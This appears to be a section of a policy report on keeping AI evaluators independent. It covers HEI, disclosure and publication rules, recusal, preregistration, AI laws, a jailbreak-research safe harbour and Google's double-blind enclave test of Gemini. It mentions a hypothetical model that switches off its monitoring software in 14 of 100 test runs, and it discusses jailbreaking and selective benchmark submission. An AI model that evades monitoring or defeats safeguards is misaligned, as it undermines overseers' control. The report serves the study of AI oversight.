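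### The Health Effects Institute

In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and car and engine manufacturers set up the Health Effects Institute (HEI) in Boston to study how air pollution affects health. Neither side trusted the other's science. The EPA wanted evidence to base its rules on, and the manufacturers had to pay for whatever the rules required. They agreed to split the institute's core budget equally and appointed a board of respected outsiders, chaired by Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor.

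The sponsors' money passes through several hands before it affects a finding:

1. The EPA and the manufacturers pay into one budget, so no scientist has a particular company as a client.
2. A research committee of independent scientists invites proposals, chooses the projects and follows their progress.
3. A separate review committee, whose members had no part in choosing the project, examines the final report.
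4. HEI publishes the report together with the reviewers' commentary, whether or not the result suits a sponsor.

In the third step, HEI asks other people to judge the study, because those who picked it and defended its budget have a reason to think well of it. Publishing the commentary also lets critics state their objections outside the study's own text.

HEI has published results unwelcome to each of its sponsors. In the 1990s, researchers at Harvard found that people in the most polluted of six American cities died at a rate 26 percent higher than people in the least polluted one, after allowing for smoking and other differences. The EPA relied on this study and a larger one by the American Cancer Society when it proposed limits on fine particles. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data, but Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality, so it asked HEI to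 arrange an independent check instead. A team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa repeated the analysis with the original data and put the difference at 28 percent. HEI published this result in 2000, although the car industry paid half of its core budget.

Two years later, the unwelcome result was one for the EPA. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University, whose HEI-funded study of 90 cities had linked daily pollution to daily deaths, found that a default setting in their statistical software had distorted the estimate. The correction cut the estimated rise in deaths from 0.41 percent to 0.27 percent for each 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre of air, and another method gave 0.21 percent. HEI had the new analyses reviewed and published them in 2003, without needing either sponsor's consent.

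Critics of the Harvard and Cancer Society studies did not accept a check they couldn't repeat. In 2013 a House of Representatives committee subpoenaed the EPA for the data. In 2017 the epidemiologist James Enstrom reanalysed an early version of the Cancer Society data, found no link between fine particles and deaths, and faulted HEI's earlier work. Krewski and others replied that Enstrom had used a shorter follow-up and poorer measurements of pollution. So a confidential second opinion can settle whether the first team calculated correctly, but it doesn't convince people who distrust both teams. A second evaluator given the evidence behind METR's assessment of Anthropic's acceleration would probably face the same distrust.

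HEI's sponsors still have some influence over what it studies, because HEI consults them when it draws up its five-year research plans. HEI is also slow. Its check on the Harvard study took three years and came out after the EPA had adopted its limits. In that time, an AI company would have replaced the model being studied several times.

By contrast, the German carmakers Volkswagen, Daimler and BMW, at first with the parts maker Bosch, funded a research group, known by its German initials EUGT, without government money. In 2014 the group had a laboratory in New Mexico expose monkeys to exhaust from a Volkswagen Beetle to show that modern diesels were clean. Volkswagen had supplied the car, which contained the software that reduced emissions during tests. The laboratory's lead scientist said he hadn't known about the software. Pooling the companies' money didn't prevent this, because the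 companies ran the group and one of them controlled the car being tested.

Besides pooled money, an AI fund modelled on HEI would need a board that the companies don't appoint, a committee that assigns evaluators to companies, and a separate group that reviews the evaluators' reports. Anthropic now chooses its own evaluators and pays one of them, Accenture, and this structure would deal with that problem. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund lacks the same separation because it belongs to the industry's own body.

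Two of HEI's advantages would be hard to copy in AI research. HEI's sponsors wanted different answers, so each had a reason to stop the other from interfering. A government that wants its AI companies to succeed may welcome findings that their models are safe, and so may have less reason to stop the companies from interfering. HEI's scientists can also buy a car or test city air without permission, whereas a fund, however large, couldn't buy a model that a company keeps for its own staff.

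### Disclosing who pays

Disclosure requires little of institutes, and they adopt it more readily than any other safeguard. If it is detailed enough, it lets readers decide how far to trust a report, but it doesn't restrict what a funder can do.

Epoch AI publishes funding amounts, so anyone can calculate how much it depends on Coefficient Giving. METR names its main supporters and mentions "many others", but doesn't give amounts on the same page, so the list doesn't show whether one donor provides most of the money. METR said in February that its internal confidentiality policy also covers information about funding and its relationships with AI companies. Some donors have good reasons for wanting privacy, but an institute could publish its largest funder's share of its funding without naming anyone.

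*Frontier AI Auditing* would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships. This is sensible, but a 2005 experiment suggests that disclosure could backfire if institutes do nothing else. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins with the help of advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more than when they could keep quiet, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Advisers may feel entitled to exaggerate once they have given a warning. The effect may be weaker among evaluators, who have reputations to lose, unlike the advisers in the experiment.

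### A publication clause fixed in advance

An institute that negotiates each contract from scratch will eventually give way on publication rights to a company it badly wants to work with. It can protect itself by adopting a minimum publication clause and telling every company about it before negotiations begin. Its negotiator can then say she has no authority to accept less.

METR published its general approach to risk assessments on 14 October 2026, the day after Reuters reported that AI companies wanted control over evaluators' reports. The policy provides for a redaction summary. Both reports on Anthropic that METR published on 5 November cite the policy.

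The change from the previous terms was large. Jurkovic and colleagues, whose October review was still subject to Anthropic's veto, wrote that they expected different terms in future. It's hard to say how much METR's policy contributed to the improvement, because Anthropic announced its own new approach a day after METR announced its policy. Companies are probably more likely to accept a standard clause when they are already under public pressure.

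The clause protects the right to disclose redactions but not the evidence itself, and Anthropic used its redaction right to remove most of the best evidence from METR's acceleration assessment. To prevent that, METR would need a second minimum term limiting what a company may redact. An institute that sets any minimum term must be prepared to walk away if a company refuses it. METR can do so more easily than most because it loses no fee and other companies want its name on their assessments, but a new firm with only one possible client can't.

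Small firms could still benefit from a clause if all evaluators adopted the same one. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. But the arrangement stops working as soon as one competent evaluator offers easier terms, and a consulting firm that sells other services to AI companies has a strong incentive to do so.

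### What researchers may tell donors

Rethink Priorities is a research institute that has worked on AI governance and animal welfare. After a former researcher complained about its rules on contact with donors, its leaders explained the rules in an online discussion. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, had asked the researcher for an opinion on a grant for work on wild animal welfare. The researcher recommended the grant but also wrote that donors shouldn't fund many researchers in that field. Open Philanthropy was one of the main funders of Rethink Priorities' own research on wild animal welfare.

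According to the researcher, management objected to the sentence because of that funding and cited it as one reason when asking the researcher to resign. The researcher later said that it wasn't the main reason and that they had already planned to leave within three months. Management said neither the email nor the disagreement was the reason for the resignation.

The policy is not in dispute. Managers want to know before a researcher sends a funder anything that could imply the funder should cut or end its support for a department, and to know roughly what the message says. They also sometimes want the institute to present a single position to its most important donors. They argued that an organisation of about 70 people needs such rules because a donor might mistake one person's opinion for the institute's.

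That is a real risk, but a researcher can avoid it by writing "this is my own view" at the top of the email. The rule's main effect is to make criticism harder to send than praise. The original email took about half an hour. Under the policy, the researcher would have had to raise the matter with a new manager, who would have passed it to the directors. The researcher said it would have been tempting not to reply at all. Suppose a donor asks 40 researchers about a field and half of them have doubts. If half of the doubters decide asking permission is too much trouble, the donor hears from 20 supporters and 10 critics. The donor then thinks two-thirds of the experts are in favour, even though nobody has censored anything.

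A grantmaker in the discussion called the policy a heavy tax on information and said he had assumed he could ask researchers for their opinions without their employer knowing. Another participant suggested that the institute publish the policy, so that donors would know when it might have affected a reply. He or she also suggested letting researchers attach their own views in a note that managers could read in advance but not change. Both changes would be easy to make, and the second would still mostly meet the managers' aim of avoiding surprises.

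Rethink Priorities handled publication better than it handled email. Its leaders refused to publish the researcher's articles on wild animal welfare under the institute's name, and said the donor had nothing to do with the decision. As the researcher remembered it, they refused because the articles were closer to opinion pieces than academic work. But they let the researcher finish the articles during working hours and publish them independently, and the researcher called it a disagreement that reasonable people could have. An institute can control what is published under its name while leaving its staff free to speak for themselves, and it would be useful to put that distinction in writing before a dispute begins.

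Rules on contact should also cover pressure from donors. When Eric Schmidt was unhappy with a statement on Google's fine, he told New America's president, who was responsible for both fundraising and the researchers. An institute can require donors to send comments on unpublished work in writing to a research director who doesn't raise funds, and keep a record of them. This is harder in an institute of 20 people, where one person often does both jobs. The requirement also can't control what donors say to researchers at social events.

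### Recusal and cooling-off periods

Recusal removes a person with a conflict of interest from work that the conflict could affect. Apollo Research recuses anyone with a financial interest in the company it is evaluating. The rule covers an employee who owns shares in OpenAI, for example, but does not appear to cover one whose partner or best friend works there.

METR uses a broader test, which Bak-Coleman quotes from its conflict-of-interest policy. Staff describe a potential conflict in full and ask whether publishing that description would leave a reasonable outsider with "materially less trust in the assessment". The test could cover friendships and past or future jobs, but METR's staff decide what a reasonable outsider would think. In the acceleration assessment, they disclosed one evaluator's job talks with Anthropic but kept that person on the project, although many reasonable people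 would have trusted the assessment less for it. Someone outside METR, such as a retired auditor, could apply the test more convincingly.

Outside standards could also help, though evaluators have so far written much of them. METR (2025) reported that its staff had contributed to AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on independence, access and transparency. Experts usually write the first rules of a new profession, but this means that some of the people who decided which ties evaluators must disclose have those ties themselves.

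*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. Someone leaving OpenAI would have to wait before assessing it, and someone assessing Anthropic would have to wait before taking a job there. The second rule addresses the more serious temptation, because the prospect of a salary from a company is a stronger incentive to favor it than having once worked there.

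Both rules would make it harder to hire. AI companies pay far more than nonprofits, and a researcher might not join an evaluator if doing so ruled out a job at a leading company for a year or two. At an evaluator with 20 staff, the only person who understands a company's training system might also be someone who just left that company. A partial recusal is often enough in that case. The former employee can explain the system and tell colleagues which documents to request, while someone else writes the conclusions. Recusal can't resolve a conflict that everyone at the institute shares, such as dependence on the same donor.

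### Committing to publish before the results are known

An institute can write down what it will test, what counts as a failure and when it will publish, and deposit the plan with someone else before the first run. The hypothetical institute would commit to 100 runs, count a run as a failure if the model switches off the software monitoring it at any point, and promise a report within 60 days of the last run. If the model then failed 14 times, the company couldn't persuade the institute to redefine failure or to treat the exercise as a pilot never meant for publication.

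Some scientific journals go further with *registered reports*, in which editors review a study's plan and agree to publish the paper whatever the result. Anne Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the registered reports. Part of the gap may exist because researchers choose this format for riskier ideas or for repeating doubtful studies, but the gap is too large to dismiss. AI evaluators could ask a journal or a university to review their plans and commit to publication in the same way, although most journals would be too slow for a test that must finish before a product launch.

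A public register would also prevent assessments from being dropped unnoticed, since readers would know which ones had begun. Companies may refuse to take part for that reason, or because the entry would reveal that an unreleased model exists. The institute could instead deposit a sealed plan with a third party, who would open it when the company releases the model or on a fixed date, whichever comes first. Sealing the plan would also keep the test questions from the company, so it couldn't train the model to pass.

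Registration alone doesn't ensure that results are published, and Oostrom couldn't find results for most of the registered antidepressant trials. Someone has to check the register and ask about the missing reports. The most important discovery in a safety test may also be a behaviour that nobody thought to include in the plan. The institute should remain free to report it, with a note that it was unplanned.

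For its study of the 2020 American election, Meta worked with outside academics, led by Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, on experiments with users of Facebook and Instagram. The academics took no pay from the company, registered their plans in advance and had the final say over the papers. Meta could object only on privacy or legal grounds. The first four papers came out in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023.

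The project had also appointed an independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He found the research sound but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and advised against using it as a model. The academics had to rely on Meta's staff, who handled the raw data, to tell them which questions it could be used to answer. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues reported that Meta had temporarily changed Facebook's usual feed to show less news from untrustworthy sources during an experiment comparing that feed with a chronological one. The academics controlled the analysis and the text, but their registered plans couldn't have prevented Meta from changing the product they were studying.

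## Laws and technical methods that reduce the need for a sponsor's consent

An institute's own rules, like the terms of Meta's election study, work only if the company accepts them. If it doesn't, outsiders need a law that overrides the refusal, a way to test the product as ordinary customers, or a testing method that poses less risk to the company.

Most of the laws that help protect people who report a danger to an authority. Few protect anyone who tells the public.

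| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who has to comply | Does it protect publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of the largest models | No, only employees' reports to authorities and managers |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits start in January 2028 | Developers with revenue above $500 million | The developer has to publish a summary |
| EU code of practice | In use since August 2025 | Companies that signed it | Partly, through a promise not to retaliate |
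| EU whistleblower rules | Cover breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Employers in the EU | Yes, in limited circumstances |
| Article 40 of the EU Digital Services Act | Access to non-public data since October 2025 | The largest platforms and search engines | Yes, researchers have to commit to publishing |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Six companies | No reported right to publish |

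### California and Illinois

SB 53 covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, but most of its requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. When one of these large developers releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

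The company may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Anthropic's right to redact "any non-public information" from METR's reports was much less restricted. The California rule doesn't help METR, though, because it covers only documents the company itself has to publish.

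Developers also have to report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. These can include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but not if it does so in a test designed to draw out that behaviour. So the hypothetical company whose model switched off its monitoring software in 14 of 100 test runs probably wouldn't have to report the result.

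California's SB 53 protects some AI company employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It bans retaliation against them for reporting the danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, and bans contracts that would stop them from doing so. The law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks, and it doesn't protect them if they go to a newspaper.

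It doesn't protect outside evaluators at all. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives them a little protection, because it lets anyone disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. But many dangerous ways of training a model are probably legal, so the Act would be little help to an evaluator who wanted to report them.

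Illinois has gone further on audits. MINT Research reports that under SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, large developers will have to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. A company could no longer avoid outside scrutiny by refusing every evaluator. But it would still choose the auditor and publish the summary, and a compliance audit may not cover the question an evaluator thinks most important.

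### What European law adds

The EU's AI Act requires companies to test their most powerful general-purpose models and reduce the risks. A company can show that it complies by following a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Signatories have to bring in qualified outside evaluators before releasing such a model, unless it is about as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or they searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception could become convenient for companies because there are so few evaluators.

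The code comes closest to a right to publish in its rules on monitoring a model after release. Signatories must give some outside evaluators free access and promise not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing their findings. The evaluators must follow the company's procedure for disclosing flaws, which can't delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

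Six weeks is much shorter than the 150 days that a university contract can allow, but the promise has gaps. It appears among the rules for released models, so it may not protect an evaluator who signs a confidentiality agreement to test an unreleased one. The company also makes the first judgement about whether a longer delay is necessary. If a company blocked a report, the evaluator would probably have to complain to the Commission's AI Office and hope that it acted, because the companies made their promises to the Commission.

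The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors as well as employees, and they can go public if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. This is the strongest protection for speech in the table, but it covers people who learn of a breach through their work, so it does not protect a researcher who has an alarming result but no evidence of a breach.

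Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers access to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator for non-public data to study the risks these services pose in the EU. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and commit to publishing their results free of charge.

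The platform can object that the data would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but it must propose another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides rather than the company with the strongest interest in withholding the data. Platforms must also publish catalogues of the data they hold, which would have helped the academics who had to ask Meta's staff what they could learn from its data. The Commission has enforced these rules, fining X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

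AI safety researchers can use Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act to study how a recommendation system affects teenagers, or how AI-generated posts spread. It doesn't give them access to unreleased models or their training records. A chatbot comes under the Act only if the Commission designates it as a very large platform or search engine, and even then researchers could ask only for data relevant to the service's risks in the EU. A similar law for AI developers would need to cover models that companies use only internally, because the public has no other way to learn about them.

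### The White House Accord and federal proposals

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of oversight in the two-page text:

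1. The company sets up controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from both sets of auditors.

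The original accord had no dates. On 3 December the White House said the companies had agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They also committed to have minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have the board committee meet by that date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which carries a Reuters report.

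Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors do not have to finish by any set date. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on New Year's Eve and still have no findings for a year. The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

The accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO*. Anthropic, for example, might satisfy the accord with either METR or Accenture, though it pays only Accenture. Desai's own firm sells AI audits and would gain from rules that favour accredited firms.

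The published descriptions don't give either of them a right to publish. The auditor's findings go to the board, which helps if the directors didn't know about a problem but doesn't help customers. Financial auditors also report to a board committee, but American law makes listed companies publish the auditor's opinion, so investors find out if an auditor won't approve the accounts. According to the accord, its measures might eventually become law. Congress could then also require companies to publish the AI auditor's opinion, including any statement that the company withheld important evidence.

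Existing federal proposals focus on disclosure to government officials. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report AI dangers to regulators, Congress or their managers, even if they had signed confidentiality agreements. It's unclear whether it would cover a METR employee who works inside Anthropic but isn't paid by it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers submit advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers could no longer refuse a test, but the government would control what the public learned. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

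Congress has also had to work without access to the administration's framework for reviewing new models. In September a coalition asked the White House to release it, arguing that policymakers need full access while they write legislation (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

### A safe harbour for testing released models

A researcher who tests a model that is already on sale needs no access agreement, so the company doesn't get to approve her draft. It can still close her account or threaten to sue. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a February 2025 policy brief from Stanford HAI, reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research.

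To find out whether ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would help an attacker, a researcher has to try to trick it into ignoring its safeguards, which is called jailbreaking. The companies' terms of service prohibit this, even for research into national security threats. The terms also commonly forbid harmful requests, automated querying and reverse engineering. These rules make sense for ordinary customers, and a company can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal from its logs, since both type the same prompts.

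In the legal part of the proposed safe harbour, the company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow accepted rules for disclosing flaws. In the technical part, it promises not to suspend their accounts for the research. To keep criminals from claiming the same protection, a university or another outside body could vet researchers or review suspensions. Someone who stole customers' data or sold a working attack would not be protected.

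The technical part may matter more in practice. Lawsuits against AI researchers are rare, but a company can suspend a researcher's account in a few seconds, which stops the study. Without the account, she can't repeat her runs if the company disputes the results.

Researchers who look for flaws in ordinary software already have some legal protection. Many companies promise not to sue them, and since 2022 the US Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main computer crime law. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a similar copyright exemption for AI research, largely because the obstacles came from companies' terms and account bans, which copyright law doesn't control.

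Companies have adopted parts of the safe harbour proposal since the Stanford brief, though no leading developer appears to have adopted all of it. The most important part adopted is the EU code's promise not to retaliate, but this covers only evaluators the company has accepted, and the safe harbour was meant for everyone else. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to find flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can choose to offer.

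Some companies also invite selected researchers to attack their models for a reward. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who found a single jailbreak that defeated all its biology safeguards on GPT-5. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts and findings. Keeping the prompts secret is easy to defend, but the agreement also lets OpenAI decide whether anyone else learns that a jailbreak worked.

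A safe harbour can restore the company's veto if it protects only researchers who follow the company's disclosure policy, and that policy requires permission to publish. A researcher who publishes without permission then loses her protection. The policy therefore needs a deadline after which she may publish without it. Even with a deadline, a safe harbour covers only research on systems that customers can access, so it wouldn't have helped METR study Anthropic's internal models.

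### The double-blind test of Gemini

Evaluators and AI companies conflict over access partly because of what each would have to reveal. If an evaluator tests a model over the internet, the company receives the test questions and might train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident. If the company instead sends the evaluator the model, it risks losing control of the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which are expensive to produce.

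In summer 2026, Google let outsiders test one of its models without either side revealing its secrets to the other. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit run by Miles Brundage, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model that was about a year old. It used questions about weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime that no model had processed before. The questions came from MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium that maintains a safety test called AILuminate. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second test with its own questions. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, supplied the system that coordinated both tests.

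The tests ran in a *secure enclave*, a computer whose processor encrypts everything in its memory so that even the owner of the building can't read it. Each chip contains secret numbers from the factory, which it uses to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a procedure with seven steps:

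1. The company prepares the model and the evaluator prepares the questions.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power.
3. Both ask the enclave for its signed fingerprint and check that it is running the software they agreed on.
4. If necessary, they exchange dummy versions of the model and the test, so that each can write code that works with the other's.
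5. Both send their real material to the enclave in encrypted form, with any secret parts of their code blacked out.
6. Each reviews the other's code. The system checks that the blacked-out parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
7. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever they chose in advance.

Step 6 solves the hardest problem. Google doesn't want to show AVERI how its model runs, but AVERI can't let unknown code handle its questions, because the code might copy them to Google. Even secret code consists of simple, publicly known operations, such as adding two tables of numbers. If the hidden parts can use only publicly known operations, AVERI can be confident, without knowing what those parts do, that they won't leak the questions.

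#### Where Google remained trusted

The pilot fell short of this design. Running Gemini entirely on open-source components was too much work, so some of Google's own code remained, and Trask and colleagues acknowledge that "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that its fingerprint matched the published source code, and Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running.

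These gaps matter more because the computers belonged to Google, the company AVERI wanted to hide its questions from. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider, in this case Google, and the chip manufacturer don't work together against them. It is also vulnerable to physical attack. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with access to the machine and equipment costing under $1,000 could extract secret keys from enclaves of the kind Google used. Nobody has suggested that Google did this, and it would have made no sense to risk a scandal over a few questions for an old model. But a company would have much more reason to cheat on a test that decides whether it may launch its flagship model.

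Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), was less careful than the technical report in saying that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". More accurately, Google would have had to subvert its own systems to see them. That is still a big improvement on an ordinary test, where the prompts arrive on Google's servers in plain text.

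Half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as their employer, and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* names Google among its early funders. AVERI took no payment for the test, according to MINT Research, and refuses cash from the leading AI companies, though it accepts free credits from Google DeepMind and others. A repeat of the test on another company's cloud, with a team that has no ties to Google, would be more convincing than any further account from the people involved in this one.

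Computing overhead may not be the main obstacle to repeating the pilot. *Frontier AI Auditing* warned in January that the technique needed to become much more efficient before it could handle leading models. Trask and colleagues put the overhead below 5 percent, but they take that figure from NVIDIA's measurements of its own chip. They found that legal agreements and code review took more effort. The pilot needed only one graphics processor. The largest models need many working together, and nobody has yet run a double-blind test at that scale.

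#### A protected test with an unpublished result

AVERI decrypted and graded Gemini's answers, then gave Google a confidential report. The public got a detailed description of the method but no safety score. Leaving out the score wasn't suppression, since the pilot was meant to try out the technology, but it shows that the enclave does little to get results published. The seven steps don't require the parties to send the result to anyone else, and the test can't start without the company's approval.

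If the parties agreed beforehand, the same enclave could release a signed score to the public as soon as the test ends, before the company has seen it. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues propose a similar system in which users can also check that the model they are talking to passed. Without that check, an enclave can prove which model it tested but not that customers get the same one.

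Automatic release wouldn't be enough if the company could choose which tests to run. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tried 27 private versions of its models on a public leaderboard. If 27 equally good models take a test, the highest score will be about two standard errors above the models' true level, so a company that publishes only its best result makes its model look better than it is. The enclave would still sign that score. To prevent this, someone would have to keep a public count of every version that entered the enclave.

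Double-blind testing could still strengthen an evaluator's bargaining position. An evaluator who has seen only the model's answers knows nothing about its training or computing power, so the company has much less to redact and would struggle to justify keeping the failure rate secret.

This works for questions that a fixed test can answer. METR's assessment of Anthropic's acceleration relied on interviews, staffing figures and judgement, which a fixed test cannot score. MINT Research reports that the scope agreed with OpenAI for the investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face excluded how the agents' behaviour had arisen during training, which was perhaps the most important question, and an enclave could not have widened that scope. Even for a suitable test, *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* points out that the two sides still have to agree on what the box should do and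 what happens when it is wrong. If Google had disputed AVERI's grading, for instance, an outsider would have needed to see the questions and answers to settle the dispute, but the system is designed to keep those hidden.
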